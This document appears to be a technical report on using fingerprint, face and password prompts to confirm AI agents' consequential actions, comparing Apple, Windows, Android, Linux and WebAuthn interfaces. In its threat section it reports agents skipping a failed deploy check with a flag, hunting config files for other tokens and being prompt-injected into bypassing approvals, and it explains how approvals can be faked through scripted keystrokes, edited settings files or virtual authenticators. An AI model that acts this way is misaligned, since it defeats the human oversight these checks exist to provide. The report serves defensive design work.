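# Fingerprint, face and password prompts as confirmation for AI agent actions

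## What a fingerprint or password prompt is meant to confirm

Laptops and phones can require a fingerprint, a face scan or a password from the person using them before they unlock, make a payment or reveal a stored secret. The dialog that requests it is called a presence prompt. The operating system displays the prompt, checks the response and returns little more than a pass or fail result to the app that requested the check.

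During 2026, several companies and individual developers began to add presence prompts to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). Most of what an agent does on a computer is easy to undo, but making a payment, deleting data, releasing a password or launching new software often is not. For these consequential actions, the prompt is meant to confirm that a person approves the action before it happens.

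Standards bodies and vendors have taken up the same problem. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, announced a working group on how AI agents authenticate and act for users. The scope of its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* includes distinguishing user-initiated actions from agent-initiated ones. McConvey (2026) reports in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* that the identity company iProov proposed a protocol in September that would link a machine-readable action to an assertion that a person was present and approved it.

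### A deployment to production

Suppose a coding agent on a developer's laptop has edited an online shop's code to correct how it calculates sales tax. The agent has run the tests and now requests permission to deploy the new code to production, the live servers that customers use. A faulty deployment could overcharge customers within minutes, and restoring the old code would not refund them, so the company wants a person to confirm the deployment first.

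A login doesn't show whether the developer or an agent ran a command. Agents usually inherit the keys and tokens in the developer's environment, as Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator*, so the deployment server receives the developer's name either way.

The simplest confirmation is a question in the agent's own window. In the manual mode that Anthropic documents for its coding agent, Claude Code, the window shows the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The options are yes, no, and usually a yes that also covers similar commands in future. The program around the language model enforces the answer, so the model cannot override a rule through the text it generates. This enforcement is useful, but a yes is weak evidence that a human answered, because software running under the developer's account can produce the keystrokes and clicks that the window accepts. A script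 can start the coding agent inside a terminal that the script controls and type "yes" into it. With the automation permissions that many developers grant, the script can also move the pointer and click.

The saved approvals have a similar weakness. Claude Code keeps them in a settings file inside the project. It guards that file against the agent's edits, but any other program with the developer's permissions can change it. Ganesan lists exploits from 2025 and 2026 that used settings files in code repositories to bypass coding agents' trust prompts, and attributes them to the general problem of safeguards running inside the process they are supposed to constrain.

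On many installations, nobody answers the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting, standard on several subscription plans, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. If the tax fix goes live under that setting, the company can't tell from the lack of an objection what the developer thought.

### What the operating system adds

Security engineers group evidence of a person's identity into authentication factors: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone, a key card) and something you are (a fingerprint, a face). A second factor helps only if an attacker who has captured the first cannot also produce the second. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that a "yes" given in the agent's own channel fails this test, because whoever controls the agent can supply it.

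An agent cannot answer a fingerprint prompt with keystrokes, because the developer has to touch a sensor and the device compares the print with the enrolled ones. Companies cite this requirement when they adopt the prompts. da Silva (2026), in *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows*, explains that the company Tempo wanted a physical act at the keyboard because malware can use any token stored on a laptop. North Pole Security's *Announcing Touch ID for Santa* recommends Apple's fingerprint reader, Touch ID, for risky commands and for coding agents because it requires "an intentional, physical presence check". A password is weaker in this respect, since a program that has learned it may be able to enter it. Many fingerprint prompts share this weakness because they accept a passcode as a fallback.

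The laptop checks the fingerprint, but the deployment server is a different machine, so most designs use a public-key signature to send it evidence of a successful touch. The signer holds two mathematically related keys. The private key turns a piece of data into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed exactly that data. The check fails if even one character of the data changes.

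The private key must be stored where the agent cannot copy it. Many computers have a secure chip for this, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in PCs. The chip creates and stores the key, and signs with it without releasing it. It can also require the user to authenticate before it signs with this hardware-backed key. In Tempo's system, da Silva writes, the key is stored in the Secure Enclave, each use requires Touch ID, and any change to the enrolled fingerprints invalidates the key.

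For the tax fix, the server would send a request to the laptop, the developer would touch the sensor, the chip would produce a signature, and the server would check it before deploying anything. If the signed data identify the exact version of the code and the servers it is going to, the approval is valid only for that deployment. If the data contain only a random number, the signature shows that the developer touched the sensor, but not which deployment they approved.

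Passkeys use the same mechanism for websites. A passkey is a key pair that belongs to one site and replaces a password there. The site sends a random challenge, and the user's device signs it after a gesture such as a touch. The browser adds the site's address to the signed data, so a look-alike site cannot collect a signature that works on the real one. Ganesan regards the gesture as an obstacle for agents that need to log in unattended. That same obstacle makes the gesture useful for confirming a deployment.

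Isolating the program that holds the keys from the agent makes it harder for that program to show a prompt. Dialogs appear in a graphical session, which is one user's logged-in desktop. A system daemon is a background process that runs outside any such session, often from the moment the machine starts. Ganesan's design gives the keys to a daemon because the component that signs has to run outside the agent's user account or sandbox, but a daemon has no desktop on which to show a dialog. Tempo instead uses a per-user background process, which Apple calls a LaunchAgent (the name is unrelated to AI agents). It runs inside the session and can show the prompt, but it normally runs under the same account as the coding agent, which leaves it less protected from that agent.

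### Four questions in one touch

Da Silva says the goal of Tempo's system is to answer the question "Did an authorized human intend this specific action?", which combines four separate questions.

- Is a human there?
- Is that human the enrolled user?
- Did they see this action?
- Did they want it?

A test of user presence checks whether a human is there, and anyone's touch can pass it. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard that passkeys are built on, defines the test as an interaction, typically a touch, with a yes-or-no result.

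User verification also requires a PIN, a password or a biometric (a fingerprint, a face or another bodily trait that a machine can recognize) to tell one user from another. It does not establish who that user is. According to the standard, people who enrol fingerprints on the same device or know the same PIN all count as the same user. For example, if the developer's partner once added a fingerprint to the laptop, the partner can approve deployments.

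The standard covers the remaining two questions with the term user consent, which it says "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", but it has no test for consent. W3C notes that users often indicate consent with a physical gesture. The signed response carries one flag for presence and another for verification, but neither records whether the user read the prompt.

The official term "authentication intent" can cause a similar confusion. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as confirmation that a person means to authenticate, obtained by requiring them to do something such as press a button. The purpose is to stop malware from logging in without the user's knowledge. But a person can mean to authenticate without knowing what the authentication is for. For the shop, the intent that matters is the developer's decision that this specific deployment, with these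 details, should happen.

A fingerprint prompt can confirm that the enrolled user is present without confirming that they saw or wanted the action. The developer is running four agents and expects a fingerprint prompt from the password manager soon, because one of them needs a database password. The tax agent's deployment prompt appears first. The developer glances at the familiar dialog and touches the sensor. The print matches, the chip signs, the server accepts the valid signature, and the code goes live before a colleague has reviewed it. Nobody forged anything and every component worked as its makers intended, but the developer did not see the deployment and did not want it.

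The scene is invented, but the conditions for it are ordinary. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* (Kovyrin, 2026) describes running many agents in parallel on a Mac with the password manager 1Password. The Touch ID prompt made sense when Kovyrin ran a single command in a single terminal. With many agents, Kovyrin could no longer tell which one had triggered a prompt, which secrets it wanted, or which command would receive them. The fingerprint check worked throughout, but Kovyrin lacked information about the action being approved. This is one developer's experience and doesn't provide an error rate.

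People lost money this way in an older case that involved no AI. WeLiveSecurity's *Scam iOS apps promise fitness, steal money instead* (2018) describes two iPhone apps that asked users to scan a fingerprint to see a personal diet plan. While the finger rested on the sensor, the apps showed a payment request for 99.99 or 119.99 dollars, or 139.99 euros, for about a second. If the user had a payment card linked to their Apple account, the payment went through. The report relies on users' complaints and videos, so the number of victims is unknown. The fingerprints belonged to the account holders, who thought they were approving a diet plan.

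The trick did not work on owners of the iPhone X, which had no fingerprint reader and required a double press of the side button to pay. It is harder to trick people into making a gesture they associate with payment than one they make all day for other reasons, such as touching the fingerprint reader on a developer's laptop.

A developer can also see an action without deciding they want it, for example by reading every word of the dialog and then touching the sensor out of habit. Or they might want the tax fix live without seeing that the same build contains an unrelated change to the customer database, which the dialog never mentioned. To see the action at all, the developer needs a trusted display, meaning a screen or dialog whose content the agent can neither write nor imitate. An operating system's prompt is at best partly trusted, because the system draws the frame but the requesting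 program often supplies the sentence of explanation inside it.

### Three threats

How useful a presence prompt is depends on what it has to stop. Most of the discussion concerns three cases, which run from weakest to strongest.

The mildest case is a mistaken agent, which is trying to help but gets something wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behavior, where the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would allow, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and one that attempted migrations (changes to the structure of the data) on a production database. With a mistaken agent, almost any pause in which a person reads the request will help, and a click in the agent's own window may work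 as well as a fingerprint.

Anthropic also describes two agents that tried to get around obstacles without being hostile. One had a deploy command fail a preliminary check and tried again with a flag that skipped the check. The other hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. If the tax agent can find a route to production that has no prompt, it may take that route simply because the first one was blocked. The confirmation check therefore has to sit where every deployment must pass, usually on the server.

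The next case is a manipulated agent that has the user's ordinary permissions. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read and then follow as if they came from its user. Ganesan cites a case from 2025 in which a malicious issue (a public bug report) led an agent to read private code repositories and publish their contents. On the shop's laptop, the planted text might be an instruction in a tax library's documentation to add a file and deploy at once. Malware in an installed package has much the same access. Ganesan also lists a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for them.

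An attacker in this position can read the developer's files, start programs, open a window that resembles a system dialog and write the summary that the developer reads before approving. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) confirms through experiments that injected text can make agents built on many current models bypass approval steps that depend on something the agent can access. But the attacker cannot supply a fingerprint or copy a key out of the secure chip. Presence prompts help most here, because a deployment that could have happened silently now requires the developer's fingerprint. The attacker then has to get the developer to touch the sensor, but can choose when the prompt appears.

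Anthropic also names misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a cause of dangerous actions. This doesn't change what the prompt needs to confirm, because a misaligned agent with the developer's permissions can take the same actions as a manipulated one.

The strongest attacker is an agent or malware that controls the whole machine, with administrator rights or control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also controls the software that draws the dialog, so the developer might read "deploy tax fix" while the chip receives something else to sign. It can also record a password as the developer types it and use it later. A key that the chip releases only for a fingerprint may still require a real finger, so the prompt can still provide evidence that a person was present, but not of what they saw.

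Researchers disagree about whether to plan for an agent that fully controls the user's machine. Ganesan puts this out of scope. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that every message from the human to the remote service passes through such a machine, and they require the service to work out whether the human saw and approved the message. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that their own attacks did not need it. They defend it on the grounds that agents have already escaped from sandboxes through configuration errors, and that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Ganesan's narrower assumption seems reasonable for a small shop's tax fix, but it gets harder to defend as the potential harm from one false approval rises. Under the stronger assumption, a prompt on the laptop's own screen cannot establish what the developer agreed to.

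## Platform documentation: how the prompts work and what a success returns

A presence prompt can produce two kinds of result. Some interfaces give the calling program a yes or a no. Others let a secure chip use a private key to create a signature, which the program receives and another computer can check. Apple, Microsoft and Google each offer both, and the person touching the sensor may not notice the difference.

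With a yes-or-no interface, the calling program reads the answer and decides what to do next. An attacker who has modified that program can make it act as if the answer were yes, or remove the prompt. In the online shop example, the deployment tool on the laptop could report to the server that the developer had touched the sensor, but the server couldn't check this and would have to rely on the tool.

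With a key-based interface, the deployment tool needs a signature but doesn't hold the signing key, so even a modified tool has to get somebody to touch the sensor. It can still submit the wrong data for signing.

### Apple: LAContext, the keychain and the Secure Enclave

A program on a Mac or an iPhone requests a prompt through an object called LAContext. Apple's *LAContext* and Apple's *Local Authentication* describe the steps:

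1. The program calls a function named canEvaluatePolicy to find out whether the device can authenticate the user in the way it wants.
2. It calls evaluatePolicy and supplies a policy, which settles among other things whether a passcode will do instead of a biometric, and a sentence explaining the request.
3. The operating system shows the dialog with that sentence in it.
4. The Secure Enclave compares the finger or face with the enrolled data.
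5. The program receives success or failure, with an error code if the attempt failed.

Apple tells developers that they "receive only a Boolean result" (true or false) from a fingerprint check. The program never sees a fingerprint image, because the Secure Enclave keeps that data inaccessible even to the operating system.

A failed prompt returns more information than a successful one. For the biometrics-only policy, Apple's *LAPolicy.deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics* distinguishes between pressing the cancel button and pressing the fallback button. Evaluation also fails if the device has no enrolled fingerprint or has seen too many wrong ones. A deployment tool can use the error codes to tell the developer what went wrong, but it should treat every code as a refusal because none shows that the developer agreed.

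The calling program writes most of the dialog's text, including the explanation, and can rename the cancel and fallback buttons. The system adds the program's name, so Apple's *Accessing Keychain Items with Face ID or Touch ID* advises developers to leave it out of the explanation. macOS cannot check what the program will do after the prompt returns a result, so a dishonest deployment tool could replace "Deploy the sales tax fix to production" with "Unlock your notes" and still deploy the same code.

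OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security tests for software, demonstrates the weakness of the yes-or-no result with an iPhone app in *MASTG-DEMO-0041*. The app has a secret token written into its code. It calls evaluatePolicy and displays the token if the result is true. But the token is in the program's memory whether or not anybody touches the sensor, and an attacker who can alter the running program only needs to bypass that check. The app fails OWASP's test because its compiled code contains a call to evaluatePolicy but no call that would put the token in Apple's protected storage behind an authentication requirement.

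That storage is the keychain, the system's encrypted store for passwords and keys. OWASP's *MASTG DEMO 0043* stores the same token there with a condition attached. When the app tries to read the token, the keychain service itself requests the fingerprint and returns the token only after a match. The app can no longer skip the check, because it doesn't have the token until the check succeeds. OWASP's general advice, which follows from this comparison, is to make protected data unavailable without authentication instead of relying on the app to enforce the result.

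A keychain item is still weak evidence to a remote server that the developer has just approved an action. Once the keychain has released a deployment password, the program holds an ordinary copy and can use it ten times or send it elsewhere. The server receives a correct password, which doesn't show whether the developer touched a sensor a second ago or last week. Private keys in the ordinary keychain have a similar problem. According to Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave*, a program must briefly copy such a key into memory to use it.

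Keys created inside the Secure Enclave avoid this, because the program receives only a reference to the private key. To sign data, the program passes the data and the reference to the system, which returns the signature. The Enclave cannot import an existing key, and Apple calls the lack of any way to move a readable key in or out "fundamental to its security". The Enclave supports only NIST P-256 elliptic curve keys, and on Macs it requires a Touch Bar model with Touch ID or an M1 or later processor.

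Whether the chip requires a fingerprint depends on flags the program sets when it creates the key. The privateKeyUsage flag permits signing. Adding biometryAny makes the system authenticate the user before the key becomes available. Another option accepts only the fingers enrolled when the key is created, as Tempo's system does. The main code sample in Apple's article sets only the privateKeyUsage flag and requires the device to be unlocked. A key made that way never leaves the chip, but signing with it triggers no prompt. So an auditor who learns that a company keeps its approval key in the Secure Enclave still has to find out which flags the key was created with.

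Apple's *userPresence* flag has a misleading name. It requires a biometric or the device passcode, which is called user verification in the web standard for passkeys. A stranger could pass a user presence test on the web with a bare touch, which would not be enough to pass Apple's check.

The server also has to verify that the public key it has on file belongs to a key in the chip. The signature can't show this, because a P-256 key made in ordinary software produces signatures in the same format. If malware is already on the laptop when the developer registers the laptop, it could register its own software key and then approve deployments without any prompt. A company relying on these signatures has to take as much care over registration as over approvals.

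### Windows: UserConsentVerifier and Windows Hello keys

The yes-or-no interface on Windows is called UserConsentVerifier. A program checks that a fingerprint reader, camera or PIN is available, then requests verification and passes in a message, for which Windows accepts any text. The sample program in Microsoft's *Another example of the Windows Runtime interop pattern* (2024) passes "Just checking that it's you."

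Microsoft's *UserConsentVerifier Class* lists seven values the program can get back: verified, canceled, too many failed attempts, device busy, no device found, not set up for this user, and disabled by policy. As with Apple's error codes, only one of them, verified, is an approval.

The `UserConsentVerifier` class checks the user's identity, although its name suggests that it verifies consent and Microsoft recommends it for actions that require consent, such as a purchase inside an app. Raymond Chen (2024), in *The UserConsentVerifier confirms that the user is there*, explains its purpose with the example of a browser that requests a fingerprint before it displays a saved password. The browser already has the password and fills it into web pages without asking. The prompt only controls whether the browser shows it on screen. If an attacker has compromised the browser, Chen writes, "this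 prompt protects nothing", because the attacker can extract the password directly or patch out the call to the class.

Chen describes the intended opponent as somebody who "randomly walked up to an unlocked computer". Microsoft's *Windows Hello* addresses the same threat when it suggests the class for a banking app that is about to send money. A yes-or-no prompt works well against that person, who is physically at the computer but doesn't control its software. An AI agent can't provide a fingerprint, but it runs programs under the developer's account and may be able to change the program that requests confirmation.

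Chen adds that Windows Hello, the sign-in system whose interface the class borrows, "actually does something", because it grants access to keys in the PC's TPM. Microsoft sets out how a program and a server use these keys:

1. When the user registers, the program asks Windows to create a key pair, and the TPM generates it.
2. The program sends the public key to the server, which stores it with the user's account.
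3. When the user later requests something protected, the server sends a challenge.
4. The program passes the challenge to Windows for signing.
5. Windows requests a PIN or biometric from the user.
6. The TPM signs the challenge, and the program returns the signature.
7. The server checks the signature against the stored public key.

Windows Hello also works on machines with no TPM, where Windows creates the key in software and encrypts it. To find out whether a key is held in a TPM, a server can request an attestation, a statement from the TPM that the key belongs to it. The server checks that the certificate behind the statement leads back to a root it trusts, and that the public key in the statement is the one the program sent. A software key presented as a TPM key at registration would fail that check.

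Attestation requires TPM 2.0 or later, and a request for it can fail temporarily, so the server needs a rule for devices that don't provide an attestation. Microsoft suggests that a bank might set a lower transfer limit for them. The shop could let such laptops approve deployments to a test server but not to production. Attestation establishes only that the key is in a TPM, so the server still relies on Windows to request the PIN or fingerprint before each use of the key.

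UserConsentVerifier, one of the two Windows interfaces, lets the program explain the action but returns nothing a server can check. The signing functions in Microsoft's *KeyCredential Class* return a signature that a server can check, but they have no input for an explanation. They accept only the data to sign and, in one version, a window to attach the dialog to. A deployment tool that uses these functions therefore has to describe the tax fix in its own window, which malware on the same account may be able to imitate. Windows then asks for a fingerprint without repeating what it is for.

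### Windows: Administrator protection

Administrator protection differs from the other prompts because Windows itself controls when it appears. It covers actions that need administrator rights on the PC, such as installing software or changing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

Windows has long used a feature called User Account Control to ask for confirmation before granting these rights. Under the older arrangement, an administrator who signs in receives two access tokens, which are records Windows uses to determine what a program may do. One token gives full rights and the other gives restricted rights, but both belong to the same account and share its files and settings. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains that malware with restricted rights could exploit this by changing a shared setting that a program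 with full rights would later read. Windows also gave some of its own programs full rights without asking, and attackers exploited that too.

With Administrator protection, the user signs in with restricted rights. When a program needs more rights, Windows asks the user to authorize it, normally through Windows Hello. Windows then creates a token from a hidden account that has its own files and settings, and gives that token to the program. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) specifies that Windows destroys the token when the program ends, and that Windows no longer raises a program's rights without asking the user.

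The requesting program therefore receives administrator rights instead of a yes-or-no answer. An AI agent that wants to install a driver can't skip the prompt, because Windows will refuse the installation without those rights. But the approval covers the program for as long as it runs. If the developer authorizes a terminal window so that an agent can install one package, every later command in that window also has administrator rights. Sending the tax fix to a remote server would never trigger the prompt, because it requires no special rights on the laptop.

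In its May 2025 guidance for app developers, Microsoft wrote that it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon". In January 2026 it added a note saying it had disabled the feature after finding a reliability problem. The gradual rollout began with an optional update described in Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026). *What is new in Windows 11 for August 2026* (2026), a summary posted on a Windows forum, lists the feature among those due in the September security update. The feature is off by default and supports the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11. It does not yet support Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted PCs, where a company might well choose to run agents.

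Microsoft has also changed how it classifies Administrator protection. The 2025 guidance described a "new security boundary", but the August 2026 release notes describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary" and as a measure that hardens Windows against attempts to gain higher rights. Microsoft uses "boundary" to mean a separation it undertakes to defend, such as the one between two users' accounts. It treats security features as built on top of these boundaries, and commits to fixing flaws in only some of those features.

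Despite the new wording, Microsoft doesn't ignore flaws in the feature. In June 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded one that let an attacker who already had access to the PC bypass the protection. The notice rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists only builds older than the August update as vulnerable. Still, a company deciding how much freedom to give a coding agent should go by the 2026 description rather than the 2025 one, because the prompt makes it harder for an agent to gain administrator rights but Microsoft doesn't present it as a complete barrier.

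The August update also previews a feature that lets Windows attach a tamper-protected identifier to an AI agent's program and to every program the agent starts. When one of these programs signs in through Web Account Manager, the Windows component that handles sign-ins for apps, the request includes the identifier. A deployment server that received it could tell an agent's login from the developer's, which it can't do from the developer's name alone. The server could then require a signed approval only for the agent's requests.

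### Android: BiometricPrompt with and without a key

A user can also approve an agent's actions from a phone, which keeps the prompt off the machine where the agent runs. Android's interface for such prompts is BiometricPrompt. The app sets a title and subtitle and chooses which methods to accept. The example in Android Developers' *Show a biometric authentication dialog* accepts a Class 3 biometric, the strongest of Android's categories, or the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the screen. Android then draws the dialog and reports the outcome to the app.

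Android Developers' *BiometricPrompt* documents two versions of the call that starts authentication. The simpler one returns only the outcome and has the same weakness as evaluatePolicy. The other takes a CryptoObject, a wrapper around a cryptographic operation that the app has prepared but not completed. For an approval, the operation would be a signature with a key in Android's keystore, which can hold keys in secure hardware. Android unlocks the key for that operation if authentication succeeds.

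The wrapper adds nothing unless the key requires authentication. Developer notes on an older Android fingerprint interface, in Mozilla code indexed by Searchfox, warn that the scanner starts regardless of what the key requires, "so even keys without any requirements can be used". An app using such a key would show a fingerprint dialog and produce a valid signature, but it could produce the same signature without the dialog.

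An app chooses between two authentication requirements when it creates a key. Comments in Android's source code, in a copy kept by the e Foundation, call them "auth-per-use" and "time-based". A time-based key stays unlocked for a set number of seconds after the user authenticates. An auth-per-use key needs a new authentication for every operation, and the app selects it by setting the timeout to zero. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0330* rates zero as the safest setting, because with a timeout of minutes or hours, somebody holding the phone could trigger sensitive operations without a biometric check. Auth-per-use is the clear choice for approving deployments, because under a five-minute timeout, one touch for the tax fix could also approve whatever the agent submits during the next five minutes.

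Even with an auth-per-use key, the app can choose what to sign after the fingerprint unlocks the operation. The app begins the signing operation, shows the prompt, and then supplies the data and finishes the signature. A compromised approval app could show the tax fix in the dialog's subtitle and sign a different deployment once the user has touched the sensor. The server could verify that the user authenticated once for one signature, but it would have to trust the app to have shown the user what was signed.

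On Android, an app can obtain a certificate chain for a keystore key that records whether secure hardware holds the key, whether the key requires user authentication, and how long each authentication lasts (the timeout). The shop's server could use this evidence to refuse to register any key with a timeout above zero. The chain is more detailed than the Windows Hello TPM statement, which covers where the key is.

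### Linux: polkit, PAM and fingerprint readers

Linux divides the work among several independent components. Polkit determines whether a program with ordinary rights may have a privileged service do something for it. PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules) is a library that checks who the user is, using the methods the administrator has configured. A background service called fprintd operates the fingerprint reader.

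Suppose an AI agent on a Linux laptop wants to install a software package through the desktop's package service. The request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program sends the request to the package service, which runs with administrator rights.
2. The service asks polkit whether the program may carry out the action, which has a fixed name in polkit's records.
3. Polkit consults its rules. They may allow the action, forbid it, or require the user or an administrator to authenticate first.
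4. If authentication is necessary, polkit contacts a program in the user's graphical session that can show a dialog. Polkit calls it an authentication agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
5. A small privileged helper runs the PAM checks. One PAM module might compare a password, while another has fprintd scan a finger and report a match.
6. Polkit tells the package service whether the program has authorization, and the service installs the package or refuses.

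Polkit returns a yes or no to the privileged service instead of the program that made the request. This is better than a program running the check on itself, because the package service will still check with polkit before it installs anything, even if the agent modifies its own tools. A company could protect other consequential actions the same way, for example by giving a privileged local service sole control of the deployment credentials.

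The sentence in the dialog normally comes from a policy file written by the service's developers, which ordinary users can't edit. That makes it harder to falsify than an explanation supplied by the calling program, but also less specific. The file might contain "Authentication is required to install software" without naming the package. Polkit's command for running programs as an administrator, pkexec, does show the program's path by default. The sudo command, which developers use far more often, works in the terminal and calls PAM directly. If a fingerprint reader is configured, the developer typically sees an instruction to place a finger on it, but nothing about the command that will run.

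The dialog also runs in the same session as the user's other programs. On desktops that use X11, the older of the two common display systems on Linux, those programs can record a password as the user types it. Using a fingerprint avoids this risk.

None of this produces anything that a remote server could check. The usual fingerprint software reports a match to PAM, which passes a success code to the program that called it, and no chip signs anything. A TPM in a Linux laptop can hold a signing key and require a PIN for it, but the standard fingerprint service isn't connected to that key. Developers who want a signature usually use a separate security key, a small USB or wireless device with its own chip and touch sensor. OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to servers, supports signing keys held on these devices. These keys require a touch by default, and a server can also require a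 PIN or biometric.

### What the WebAuthn flags tell a service

The W3C's Web Authentication standard, or WebAuthn, gives services a common format for these results across platforms. It makes the authenticator, the component that holds the key, responsible for obtaining the user's consent. The authenticator may be part of the laptop, or it may be a phone or a security key. Programs outside the browser can use WebAuthn too. For example, Microsoft's *WebAuthn API* gives Windows programs access to Windows Hello and external security keys.

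The signature on a WebAuthn response covers the challenge, the site's address and a short record that the authenticator prepares. The record begins with a hash (a fixed-length summary) of the site's domain, followed by a single byte of flags and a counter that can help reveal a copied key. Because the flags are signed, malware that intercepts the response can't change a flag from 0 to 1 without invalidating the signature.

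The first bit of the flags byte stands for user presence and the third for user verification. A service can draw the following conclusions if it trusts the authenticator:

- If only the presence bit is set, the touch could have come from anyone, such as a colleague who found the developer's security key in a USB port.
- If both bits are set, the authenticator also verified the user. The bit doesn't record how, so a service that wants a fingerprint in particular can't confirm it got one.
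- If the presence bit is not set, the service has no evidence that a person took part, even if the signature is valid.

A service that doesn't check these flags may accept an approval without user verification. A site can set user verification to required, preferred or discouraged, and the default is preferred. With that setting, an authenticator that can't verify the user may return a valid signature after only a touch, with the verification bit at zero. A deployment server that checks the signature but ignores the bit would accept an approval from anyone near the laptop. The server has to require verification in its request and also check that the bit is set, because malware on the laptop could have altered the request before it reached the authenticator.

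The flags are also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. For software testing, the standard defines virtual authenticators, which run inside an automated browser and can report both presence and verification with no person involved. An AI agent that controls a browser could create one and register it as the developer's approval key. It couldn't use one to forge a signature from a security key the developer had already registered, because it wouldn't have the private key. The risk is again at registration, and the defense is again attestation, which lets the service check what kind of device it is registering. Many consumer passkeys come without attestation, so a company that needs it may have to issue security keys of a known model.

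The browser or operating system writes the prompt's text, which typically names the site and the account. The service has no standard field for adding a sentence such as "Deploy the sales tax fix". An early version of WebAuthn included an optional extension for showing transaction text on the authenticator, but W3C later dropped it. The service can put a hash of the deployment's details into the challenge, which ties the signature to those details, but the dialog doesn't show the developer the hash or the details.

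### The interfaces side by side

In the table, "remote check" means that a server can verify the result without trusting the program that passed it on. Each "yes" assumes that the server registered a genuine key and that the key requires authentication for every use.

| Platform and interface | Who writes the text shown | What a success returns | Remote check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: LAContext with evaluatePolicy | The calling program; the system adds the program's name | True | No |
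| Apple: keychain item with an access condition | The calling program; the system adds the program's name | The stored secret | No; the server sees only a correct secret |
| Apple: Secure Enclave key with an authentication flag | The calling program; the system adds the program's name | A signature | Yes |
| Windows: UserConsentVerifier | The calling program | "Verified", one of seven possible values | No |
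| Windows: Windows Hello key | Windows; the program can't add an explanation | A signature | Yes; attestation can show that a TPM holds the key |
| Windows: Administrator protection | Windows | Administrator rights until the program ends | No |
| Android: BiometricPrompt without a key | The calling app | A success message | No |
| Android: BiometricPrompt with an auth-per-use key | The calling app | One use of the key, such as a signature | Yes; attestation can also show that the key requires authentication |
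| Linux: polkit with PAM | Usually the developers of the privileged service, in a policy file | A yes to the privileged service | No |
| WebAuthn, on any platform | The browser or operating system | A signature that covers the presence and verification flags | Yes |

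## Platform documentation and user studies: passcode fallback and reused authentication

On most devices, a person who can't use the fingerprint reader can type a passcode, PIN or password instead, which is called a fallback. The program that requested the prompt often can't detect that the person used it. Some prompts also accept a double-click on a watch or a touch that happened earlier. All of these affect what the online shop's server can infer from an approval. For example, another person or a program may also have the passcode.

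### What Apple's prompts accept

A program that calls evaluatePolicy chooses between two main policies. Under one of them, deviceOwnerAuthentication, the system itself handles the fallback by requesting the device passcode on an iPhone or the account password on a Mac. The program receives the same "true" whichever method the user chose.

Under the deviceOwnerAuthenticationWithBiometrics policy, the system accepts only a fingerprint or a face. The dialog still shows a fallback button after several failures, but pressing it ends the attempt with an error. Apple advises developers to offer another method at that point, such as the app's own PIN. A deployment tool that follows this advice accepts a typed code even though it uses the biometrics-only policy.

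Keys and keychain items have their own rules. Apple's *SecAccessControl.h* (2014), a file of definitions for programmers, describes four flags that set these rules. On a Mac, "passcode" in this table means the account password.

| Flag | What unlocks the key | After someone adds or removes a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| userPresence | A biometric or the passcode | The key still works |
| biometryAny | Any enrolled finger or face | The key still works |
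| biometryCurrentSet | A finger or face enrolled when the program created the key | The key stops working for good |
| devicePasscode | The passcode | The key still works |

The userPresence flag doesn't require an enrolled biometric, so on a Mac with no enrolled fingerprints, the password alone unlocks a key protected by the flag.

Apple also provides "or" and "and" flags for combining these conditions. In the Apple forum thread *SecAccessControlCreateWithFlags `.or` & `.and`*, one developer found that "biometryCurrentSet or devicePasscode" worked as expected. Another used the same combination on a Secure Enclave key, and the system required both a face scan and the passcode. A successful face scan led to a passcode prompt, and a correct passcode after a failed scan brought the face prompt back. These are only two reports, but they are a good reason to test a combination on real devices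 before relying on it.

The program has to set the rule when it creates the key. In *Keychain ACLs*, another thread on the forum, a developer wanted to sometimes require the passcode instead of biometrics for a userPresence key. An Apple engineer replied that he saw no way to do it. A company that wants different rules for test and production deployments should therefore create a separate key for each.

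After five failed matches in a row, even across several requests, the system turns off biometrics everywhere on the device until the user enters the passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* lists other situations that require the passcode, including a restart, a remote lock command and 48 hours without an unlock. For a key with the biometryCurrentSet flag, entering the passcode only reactivates the sensor, and the developer still has to touch it before the chip will sign.

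A Mac can also accept approval from a paired Apple Watch. Kvinge (2024), in *LocalAuthentication iOS xcode16.0 b1*, reproduces Apple's notes for programmers, which explain that the wearer confirms by double-clicking the side button. If the program allows both methods, the Mac requests a fingerprint while the request to the watch runs in parallel. The double-click is a physical act, so an agent can't supply it by typing, but nothing checks whose finger pressed the button. The watch may not remove the password either. On Macs without a Secure Enclave, 1Password declined to support it because the login password could still open a keychain item that required the watch, according to a reply in *Why is Apple Watch authentication restricted to Secure Enclave Macs?*

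### The Windows Hello PIN and Android's screen lock

Setting up a fingerprint in Windows Hello doesn't remove the PIN, and Microsoft lets either one unlock the user's keys. In *1Password Windows authentication via Windows Hello*, 1Password's staff therefore recommend a strong PIN that includes letters.

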